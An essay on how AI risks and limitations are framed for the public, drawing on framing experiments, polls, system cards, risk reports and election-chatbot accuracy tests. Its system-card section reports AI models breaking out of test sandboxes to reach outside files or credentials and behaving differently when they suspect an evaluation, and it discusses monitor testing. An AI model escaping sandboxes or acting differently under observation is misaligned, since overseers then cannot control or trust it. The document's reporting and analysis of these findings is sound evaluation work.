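Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen ran one of the larger experiments on this subject in May 2024 and published it in *Science Communication* in 2025 as *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States*. They gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group then went straight to the questions, while two other groups first read a mock news article of about 400 words, one group on AI's benefits and the other on its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects. In education, for example, the benefit was lessons tailored to each student, and the risk was that students might never learn to write.

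| Change compared with the control group (seven-point scales) | Benefit article | Risk article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation of AI | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

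A change of −0.67 is equivalent to two in three readers each moving one point toward opposing AI's development. The change for regulation is equivalent to one in five readers moving one point. The risk article therefore turned people against AI much more than it persuaded them that the government should regulate it. The benefit article made people more favorable to AI but did not clearly make them think regulation was less important.

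The figures for support for development call for some caution. Palm and colleagues report the same two figures, 0.24 and −0.67, for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no similar test for the control group, so people in the article groups may have been more patient.

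### Why praise for AI barely lowers support for regulation

Palm and colleagues expected good news about AI to make people less keen on regulating it, but they did not find this effect. Two other experiments do not provide clear evidence of it either, though they might seem to.

In the older experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues showed 1,936 American adults a definition of AI in March 2020. Participants then read a sentence about how AI could improve lives, one about how it could end humanity, both or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Support differed clearly between the hopeful and frightening versions, but neither differed clearly from the version with no added sentence.

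Pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with pictures of Siri and Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening one came with pictures of villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Illustrating a sober story about AI risk with a killer robot may therefore change its effect.

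Bingaman and colleagues measured support for developing, funding and banning AI, but they did not test whether the sentences changed support for regulation, which is a separate question. In a survey with the same dates, the University of Delaware's *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* found that most Americans supported developing AI and that a majority also favored regulating it.

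The more recent experiment did cover regulation, though only one kind. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI and the environment or no text. The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings. The negative text compared AI's demand for electricity with that of whole countries. Each text had two versions, one crediting a scientist and the other a news outlet, but the source made little difference to most answers.

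| Change compared with no text (scales from −100 to 100) | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The abstract reports that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the combined result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), even on a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. Only the version that credited a news outlet had a significant effect (about −6 points).

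Palm and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues may not disagree, since both results are compatible with good news lowering support for regulation slightly or not at all. If there is a real difference, the most likely cause is how closely the message matched the rule. People who read that AI saves energy have a direct reason to think environmental rules for AI companies are less necessary, but reading that AI will improve diagnosis and teaching gives them no such reason to drop regulation in general, and they may want rules that make sure the benefits arrive safely.

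*What governs attitudes towards AI* offers some support for this explanation. It reports that the benefits people see in AI affect their attitudes toward using it but not toward governing it. People apparently see no conflict between liking AI and wanting it overseen, just as they see none with aircraft.

The risk article in one experiment and the negative text in the other shifted beliefs about AI's effects by 13% to 15% of the length of the scale, but shifted support for regulation by only about 3%. Changing readers' beliefs about AI may therefore not be enough to change their minds about policy.

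### Which harms to name

Articles about AI's dangers can cover anything from biased hiring software to human extinction. Some critics object that stories about extinction may draw attention away from harms that are already happening. This objection resembles Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype, and researchers can test whether the stories have that effect.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read no headlines, as a control. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, and in later experiments how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

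Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But whatever they had read, people remained more worried about immediate harms and considered them more likely than existential ones.

The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the title suggests. In the second experiment, people who read existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate more statements, found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within the range of chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair.

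Their experiments also can't settle the whole dispute. Survey respondents can give every harm a high rating, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures can pass only so many bills in a session. A survey of readers also doesn't test critics' claim that talk of extinction takes research money from groups working on present harms.

A message can raise concern without leading anyone to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* examines which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

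Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst, and those about inequality and mental health were also weak. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been close to the middle. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can make a theme look unpopular.

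This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them persuades people. Roniger's experiment compared frightening and hopeful articles about AI catastrophe with no article, and found that every article raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. So messages about catastrophe can increase support for oversight even if they would rank below messages about jobs. The focus groups in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also complicate the result for jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but many thought retraining was their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

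The researchers are also campaigners, and they are open about wanting to mobilize the public to demand rules for AI. They point out that news of a minor's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may lead people to think such deaths are more common than they are, because people judge how common an event is partly by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). They then recommend stories of this kind for raising concern about AI, however common the harm may be. Their goal explains this recommendation, but someone who wanted to inform the public would have to reject it. Reporters have good reason to cover such a death, but a report that leaves readers with an inflated idea of how often it happens has misled them, even if they go on to support a sensible law.

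The FrameWorks Institute tested messages about a different harm, bias, in three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Most participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. All then answered questions about AI and policies to prevent it from causing harm. Some messages only defined AI, while others compared it to an amplifier that makes any bias in the data louder. The institute now advises communicators to use explanations, metaphors, specific issues and appeals to values.

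One of its explanations, tried out in group discussions, concerns software that predicts where crime will happen. The software learns from past arrests. Because police have patrolled Black neighborhoods more heavily, they have made more arrests there, so the software sends more patrols to the same streets. The explanation shows how the error arises and what a rule might do about it, such as requiring an outside check of the data.

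The survey evidence behind the advice has limits. The FrameWorks Institute compared many messages on many outcomes. It usually bases recommendations only on statistically significant results, but it also considered weaker ones when looking for broader patterns, and some of those will be due to chance. ChatGPT came out during the fieldwork, so participants in the first experiment answered before most of the public had used a chatbot.

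### What a poll offers as the alternative

Polls can show more or less support for oversight even when public opinion hasn't changed. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview from the AI governance research center GovAI, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they ask and when.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, in which support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings of the question. The institute, which publishes polls and research to inform policymakers, wrote the questions and ran the survey itself. It recruited people from online panels that anyone can choose to join.

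| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Require safety tests before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity? | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight? | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
| Create a formal review process before release? | 65% | 19% |
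| Government-led or company-led standards? | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks? | 59% | 23% |

The eight questions concern different policies, set against different alternatives, as their full text in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows. Someone could, without contradiction, want required testing and prefer that companies write the standards. To measure the effect of wording alone, a pollster would have to divide people at random and ask each group about the same policy in different words.

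Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. When voters chose between banning new data centers in their community and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban. When the other option was data centers with guardrails on their AI systems, only 38% did. The difference was even greater for a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, which 63% chose over no regulation but only 21% chose over guardrails. Both figures are accurate, so a campaigner could cite majority support for the temporary ban while an industry lobbyist cites support from only about a fifth of voters.

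The AI Policy Institute interprets the ban results as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. Many voters probably wanted some rules and chose the strict ones when the poll offered no moderate ones. But it is unclear whether the same people answered both versions. The institute says it used split samples for some questions but gives no separate group sizes for these. If everyone answered both, the earlier question may have influenced answers to the later one.

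The report's description of the survey also makes the 78% figure look stronger than it is. According to the report, the main questions included the counterargument to regulation, but the question behind the 78% mentions no cost of guardrails. Respondents chose between guardrails to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, and no new rules for AI developers. The three questions about individual policies did include critics' arguments, such as slower innovation, and support for those policies ranged from 59% to 71%. Agreement was highest for statements with no counterargument. For example, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is "a serious risk" that Congress should address.

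Most Americans still seem to want more oversight of AI, but the share who want any particular kind depends on the alternatives offered. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) describes a separate survey of 1,320 adult citizens, conducted in June and July, in which 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 61% opposed a data center near them.

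### Do reports of limitations weaken the case for oversight?

The worry is that reports of AI's limitations lower support for oversight, since people want oversight because AI seems powerful and these reports make it seem weak. Bowman has a similar concern about underclaiming, which is that people who think language models are weak may not prepare for stronger ones.

People want oversight partly because AI seems powerful, but also for other reasons. Roniger's articles about catastrophe described AI systems that could escape human control, and they raised support for regulation. The negative text about AI's electricity use also raised support for stricter rules, though it didn't portray AI as especially capable. California issued its order against Waymo after the company's cars kept driving into construction zones, which was a failure of ability.

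Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide better evidence on people's reasons in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or companies would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

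People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. People chose safety proposals more often in every country, though the difference was not statistically significant in China. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as a risk, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally.

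None of these attitudes is the same as thinking that AI is powerful. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society". A respondent could answer "risk" because they fear that AI will outwit people or that a hospital will rely on a system that makes things up. The link with unpredictability suggests that reporting some limitations could increase support for oversight, since a model that proves new theorems but miscounts coffee mugs is hard to predict. However, the survey asked about the predictability of AI's effects on society, and a reader may not connect those effects with a model's uneven abilities. The links between attitudes and preferences are also correlations, so they don't show that making AI seem riskier would change anyone's choice.

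Whether a report of limitations makes AI seem weak depends on the report. "AI can't count" probably does. "This system gets 98% of invoices right and tends to fail on handwritten ones" might make AI seem stronger to someone who had assumed it was useless. Some evidence supports the worry that reporting limitations makes AI seem weak. When FrameWorks told people that AI isn't conscious, some who had feared an AI takeover were reassured. The cards about chatbot risks that Jiawei Zhou and colleagues tested lowered trust in chatbots, but lower trust doesn't mean less support for rules, and distrust of a product is often why people want stricter rules for the company that makes it.

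Even if a report makes AI seem weak, the argument holds only if readers also conclude that AI is less dangerous. In the replication of the affect heuristic study, telling people that a technology had few benefits hardly lowered its perceived risk, though that study did not cover AI.

People can recognize that AI makes errors and still think it dangerous. In an October 2025 survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 74% of Americans agreed that even a definitive AI answer might be wrong, and 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so at least 22% of respondents must have held both views.

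None of these experiments tests a message about limitations alone, so they don't show whether reporting limitations raises support for oversight, lowers it or has no effect. Palm's risk article mentioned serious errors, but mixed them with surveillance and other harms that require AI to work well. FrameWorks compared a plain definition of AI with one that added that AI lacks awareness or consciousness. A lack of consciousness isn't a limitation in the sense meant here, because readers can't learn from it what the system gets wrong.

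Whether learning about an AI model's limitations raises or lowers support for oversight probably depends on the rule. A reader who learns that tests show a model can't help anyone make a pathogen has less reason to want emergency restrictions on that model, while one who learns that a model misreads one prescription in fifty has more reason to want accuracy standards for medical AI. Both responses are sensible, but a poll that asked only about "regulating AI" might record no change because the two shifts would cancel out.

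The date of a result also matters. A reader who sees only "AI can't do this" might drop support for testing the next model because the current one failed, but would have little reason to after learning how quickly scores rose on the Remote Labor Index.

Researchers could test the worry directly by describing the same real system to four groups, giving one its tested abilities, another its tested limitations, another both, and the last neither. They would then ask each group about two rules, such as accuracy standards for hospitals and tests for dangerous abilities before release. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 394 people in each, so four groups would need about 1,600. The effects on regulation in earlier studies were small, though, and detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about four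 times as many people.

If the experiment found that accurate reports of limitations lower support for oversight, campaigners would have a reason to avoid them. Journalists and researchers would not, because the support gained by omitting limitations would depend on readers believing something false. It would be better to report the system's abilities in the same article. That may not restore all the lost support, and someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe might consider that loss too great. But people who discover that a warning left out the system's failures may not believe the next warning, just as operators may stop believing critics who tell them that a working system doesn't work.

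### Higher support does not show better understanding

Support for oversight is easy to measure, but a rise in support does not prove that the public has understood the risks, because false stories can raise it too. If a newspaper wrongly reported that an AI system had shut down a power grid, many readers would want stricter rules.

True stories can also move opinion without making it more accurate. Brodeur and colleagues based both of their environmental texts on real publications. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read neither text rated AI's effect on the environment at about 9. The positive text raised the average to about 29, and the negative one lowered it to about −21, so at least one of them moved the average further from the truth. Readers of either text also rated themselves less informed about AI and the environment than people who read neither, perhaps because they realized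 how much they hadn't known. The experiment changed people's views on rules and subsidies, but it could not show which group had the more accurate view of AI's environmental effect.

Knowledge of AI and support for regulating it go together to some extent. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to say it needs regulation. But they counted someone as knowledgeable for correctly answering three factual questions, whose answers were "face recognition", "Anthropic" and "deepfakes". A person could get all three right without knowing how often a chatbot is wrong. *What governs attitudes towards AI* reports that experts support the use of AI more than the public does, but are no more supportive of regulating it.

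Even perfectly informed people would disagree about oversight, because they weigh its drawbacks differently. Two patients may both know that an AI system misses 3 tumours in 100 and that a new testing rule would find many of its faults but delay it by a year. The one who lives near a good hospital may want the tests, while the one who has waited eight months to see a radiologist may want the system now.

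## Reporting practice for labs, researchers and journalists

Officials who write testing rules for AI rely heavily on developers' own documentation of their systems. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed that developers publish a card of a page or two with every trained model. The card would list the model's intended uses, test data and performance. The paper called for separate performance figures for different groups and conditions, because a face analysis model with a low average error rate may still fail often on people with darker skin.

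### From model cards to risk reports

A system card covers both a model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The two products are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic notes which one it used in each test, because tests of Mythos show what the model can do and tests of Fable show what most customers will encounter.

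The card contains details that a disclaimer leaves out. For example, when Anthropic asked factual questions without letting the model look anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its overall score was about the same. An advertiser or a critic could truthfully mention only the increase that supports their case.

Anthropic's product announcement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 begins with their successes in prerelease testing. The models designed three working electronic devices and, in 30 hours, rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. These examples show customers that the models can do such work, but not how often they succeed.

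Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues at length about whether its models could cause a catastrophe. These reports go out of date quickly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report covers events only up to July 15. By mid-November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

Dated corrections help readers track such changes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out on April 7, and three days later the company added a note clarifying that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the system that monitors its models. Anyone who had quoted the first version could see what to correct.

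### What "low" means for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". The rating concerns catastrophic harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions. It doesn't cover wrong answers about tax law, or whether the model could help people make weapons, which Anthropic assesses separately. A hospital therefore can't conclude from this rating that the model reads scans reliably.

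Anthropic's risk labels have also varied. Its system card for Mythos 5 called the alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25. Five days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model's alignment risk as very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models", so one label can cover several levels of risk.

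By September, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", explaining that it had become less certain after incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light. The change therefore reflected doubt about the evidence, but readers who see only the one-word rating can't tell whether the estimated danger grew or the evidence got weaker.

The rating rests on a chain of judgments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have a severe hidden flaw in their aims that affected their behavior everywhere. It supported this with four claims, each of which made such a flaw only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The claims drew on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and an assessment of the models' behavior. System cards for later models update this argument.

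Four weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose each piece is twice as likely to appear if the model has no hidden flaw as if it has one. Four independent pieces would cut the odds of a flaw by a factor of 16. If all four depended on tests that the model could recognize and behave well in, together they might do little more than halve the odds, as one piece would alone.

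One reassuring result came from tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, far below Mythos 5's 39% but barely below Opus 5.5's 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported the improvement in the headline but included the words "in controlled tests" only in the summary.

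Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which the company said makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 1% of the cases it suspects are tests and 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases but only 10% of real ones, its measured rate of unsafe behavior will be 1.9%, while its rate in real use will be 9.1%, nearly five times as high.

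Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how Mythos 5.2's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of this effect. Suspicion might make the model behave better, worse or about the same. The card does report that reviewers found internal signs that suspicion had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

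In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a much higher figure: in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The figures don't conflict, because a model can consider the possibility without letting it affect a decision. But a journalist who wrote only that the model "knew it was being tested" 43% or 96% of the time would misreport either figure.

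In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the alignment risk is low, but complains that such ratings are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. For biological risk, Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to say what higher score would have changed its decision. The same request makes sense for alignment, because a risk rating is uninformative if no result could raise it.

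The standard for American intelligence reports requires likelihood and confidence to be stated separately. A rating that did this might read: "We think this model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against our intentions. We have limited confidence in this because the model often suspects it is being tested, and we don't know how much that affects its behavior."

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* is vaguer about a limitation. OpenAI describes invisible watermarks and attached data that help people identify images made with its tools, then says that such tools "aren't a complete solution" to deception in elections. That is true, but like "AI can make mistakes", it gives no rate and no conditions. A voter would want to know how often the watermark survives editing. The voter should also know that the checker looks for OpenAI's own marks, so a negative result doesn't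 show that a photograph is real. The comparison with Anthropic's cards is a little unfair, because they are technical documents and OpenAI wrote this page for the public, but the public page is the one voters are likely to read.

### What outside testers add

Companies benefit from rating their own models favorably, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards planned campaigns to influence people and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons, but a skeptic could still ask whether Anthropic would have set aside a reassuring score from the same test.

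Outside testers have less to gain from a good result and can find things the developer missed. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but included it in the model's card.

Outside testing still has limits, which METR describes unusually clearly. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) discloses that it worked without pay and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the text. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. This judgment supports Anthropic's conclusions about AI research but not its rating of alignment risk. In an earlier summary for Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment or whether Anthropic had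 followed its own policies.

An outside assessment can also depend heavily on the company's information. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, supplemented by a few tests of its own. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. Reporting only that "independent experts tested the model" would hide these differences.

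Outside work lets readers challenge a company's conclusions rather than rely on its word. Using internal information, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz used that estimate to dispute Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research.

### Advice for researchers and journalists

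AIhub's *How to avoid hype when promoting your AI research* (2021) gives researchers ten tips. It advises them to be specific about their achievements, avoid exaggeration, state the limits of their experiments, explain how the system works, and make clear whether other scientists support the findings. It also advises them to write accurate headlines, keep debates scientific, avoid describing machines as people, choose relevant pictures, and disclose conflicts of interest.

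Experiments support some advice of this kind better than the rest. The table also includes two recommendations that AIhub doesn't make but that follow from research on uncertainty and warnings.

| Advice | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Keep claims in line with the evidence | In a randomized trial with health press releases, careful wording made headlines slightly more accurate and did not reduce coverage |
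| Avoid pictures of killer robots | Support for AI was lowest when a frightening sentence came with pictures of film villains, but the study did not measure understanding |
| Avoid human-like language | Mixed, since such language did not raise trust overall in two studies of AI |
| Give a range instead of a vague caveat | A range cost less trust in several experiments on official statistics and similar figures, but not on AI |
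| Describe where the system fails | Helped people catch an AI system's errors in three tasks, none with a chatbot |

The other tips are sensible even without experimental evidence. A researcher who discloses company funding gives readers a reason to look for independent results, whether or not the disclosure changes how much they trust the paper.

AIhub's tips are all meant to prevent hype. A researcher could follow nearly all of them and still present the failure of an old, cheap model as a limit of AI in general, as many abstracts do. To prevent dismissal too, researchers should name the model and give the test date in the abstract, and say whether a more capable model was already available.

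Journalists have a similar checklist in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* (2022), which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled from more than 50 news articles. Some of its warnings, such as those about robot pictures and human-like language, match AIhub's. Others concern reporting practices, such as treating company spokespeople as neutral experts or printing a performance figure without its uncertainty. Another pitfall is attributing an established limitation to "skeptics", which makes a measured error rate sound like one side's opinion.

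The last warning also applies in reverse, because a reporter who attributes a proven ability to "enthusiasts" makes a test result sound like a sales claim. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the checklist before ChatGPT came out, when few readers could try a language model themselves, and it too mostly guards against hype.

### The parts of a good limitation report

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a test of chatbots' answers about voting, shows what a full report needs. In June 2026 the researchers, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation and extremism, put questions about ten American states to six chatbots in English and Spanish. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, on topics such as registration and mail-in voting, and 5 leading questions based on disputed claims. This produced 2,400 answers, including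 900 to ordinary questions in English.

| Part of the report | In this test |
|---|---|
| Task | Answering ordinary questions about how to vote |
| Model versions and date | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark, in mid-June 2026 |
| Test conditions | Free default models with web search, a new conversation for each question, and developer interfaces for all but Muse Spark |
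| Rate and denominator | 29% of 900 English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong |
| Comparator | Other chatbots, but not a search engine or an election office |
| Variation | 61% to 89% of English answers were accurate and complete, depending on the chatbot |
| What the researchers did not test | Repeated tries, follow-up questions, users' personal settings and the other 40 states |
| Consequence for the reader | A voter could miss a deadline or lack the right identification |
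| What would change the conclusion | Newer models, new election rules or different results in the consumer apps |

The rate means little unless the report defines an error. Of the English answers, 6% were wrong, 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete. (The total is 29% because of rounding.) De la Fuente and colleagues write in their summary that the wrong and outdated answers, 12% in all, could meaningfully mislead voters. But they counted an answer as incomplete only if a voter who followed it could run into trouble, such as a rejected ballot. By that definition, all 29% could do harm, so a reporter should give both figures and explain the difference.

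States United, a group that works with state officials on elections, also found that accurate answers often left out something important, such as a link to an official source. Combining too many kinds of fault in one figure can instead make chatbots seem less accurate than they are. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Someone who saw only the 90% figure might think that chatbots are almost always wrong.

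A report that reuses an old result can make it seem that nothing has changed. In May 2026, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* cited a test in which AI search tools misidentified news articles more than 60% of the time. The article acknowledged that the numbers were over a year old but claimed they "have not improved" because a newer study had found chatbots unreliable on the news. The newer study used different questions and measures, so only repeating the first test on current models could show whether the tools had improved.

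Reports should compare an AI tool with whatever the reader would otherwise use. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people should ask "what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours at a county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but was less sure now that AI tools had become more accurate. A chatbot that is wrong 12% of the time would be a bad replacement for an election office but possibly a good one for rumors on social media.

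An average can also leave out variation that matters to the reader. GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely and Gemini 84%, while the other four chatbots scored between 61% and 66%. With 150 answers per chatbot, the gap between the top two and the rest is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the other four may well be due to chance. Across all six, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with only 55% of the Spanish ones. A Spanish-speaking voter who read only the English figure would trust the chatbots too much.

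Finally, researchers can give advice before they reach firm conclusions, as long as the advice is modest enough to fit the evidence. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias, but still advised voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

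### One test, three reports

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) describes a later test of seven chatbots, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used the company's developer interface rather than the website. The nonprofit replied that it had gotten comparable results on the website.

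Companies have raised this kind of objection before. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that about 50 election officials and other experts tested five AI models in January 2024 and rated about half the answers inaccurate. Meta told Quartz that the testers had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", a model for developers rather than its public chatbot. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as chatbots' websites, but argued that many AI services run on those interfaces.

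Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, and De la Fuente and colleagues also warn that developer interfaces may lack a consumer product's election safeguards. But the objection doesn't establish which way the results would change, or by how much. Testers can find out by putting the same questions to both the developer interface and the consumer product and publishing both error rates. The nonprofit's check on the website therefore weakens the objection considerably.

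An alarmist report of the October test might read:

> AI chatbots are feeding voters lies. In a shocking new test, they gave false answers about how to vote, and Claude failed one time in three. Nobody knows how many Americans will lose their vote because they trusted a machine. Experts warn that AI is not safe for elections, and the companies are just making excuses.

A dismissive one might read:

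> Fears about chatbots and elections are overblown. In an October test, chatbots answered 86% of questions about voting correctly. Claude's poor score came from a developer tool that no voter uses. Chatbots just repeat what they find online, as search engines have done for decades, and anyone with common sense can spot a mistake.

A calibrated version needs no more space:

> In an October 2026 test of seven chatbots, 14% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The share was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic says part of the test may have bypassed some safeguards, but the testers report similar results on Claude's website. Your election office can confirm deadlines and ID rules.

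The calibrated version replaces "lies" with "wrong or outdated", because a lie requires an intention to deceive and an old deadline is a different fault from an invented one. It also restores the overall rate, which the alarmist report replaced with Claude's. Adding ChatGPT's rate shows readers that their choice of chatbot matters.

The sentence about lost votes should be cut because the test counted bad answers, not people who failed to vote. Some voters would have checked the answer or noticed the error in time. "Experts warn" names nobody, so a reader can't judge what the experts know. "Making excuses" dismisses Anthropic's objection without stating it, while the calibrated version gives both the objection and the reply.

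The dismissive report got its 86% by subtracting the 14% of answers that were wrong or outdated, but some of the remaining answers may be incomplete. In the June test, the same subtraction would have given 88%, although only 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. The October figure therefore supports the claim that 14% of answers were wrong or outdated, but not that 86% were right.

The claim about a developer tool exaggerates Anthropic's objection, which concerned only part of the test and some of the safeguards. It also leaves out the nonprofit's reply. The comparison with search engines is misleading too, because a chatbot can combine several pages into one answer and drop an exception along the way. Common sense won't help a voter notice that a registration deadline is wrong by a week, since someone who knew the deadline would not have asked.

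With the calibrated version, readers can keep using a chatbot to understand the voting process while they confirm the details that could lose them their vote. The two extreme versions are less useful because the alarmist one implies that readers should avoid chatbots and the dismissive one implies that they don't need to check the answers.

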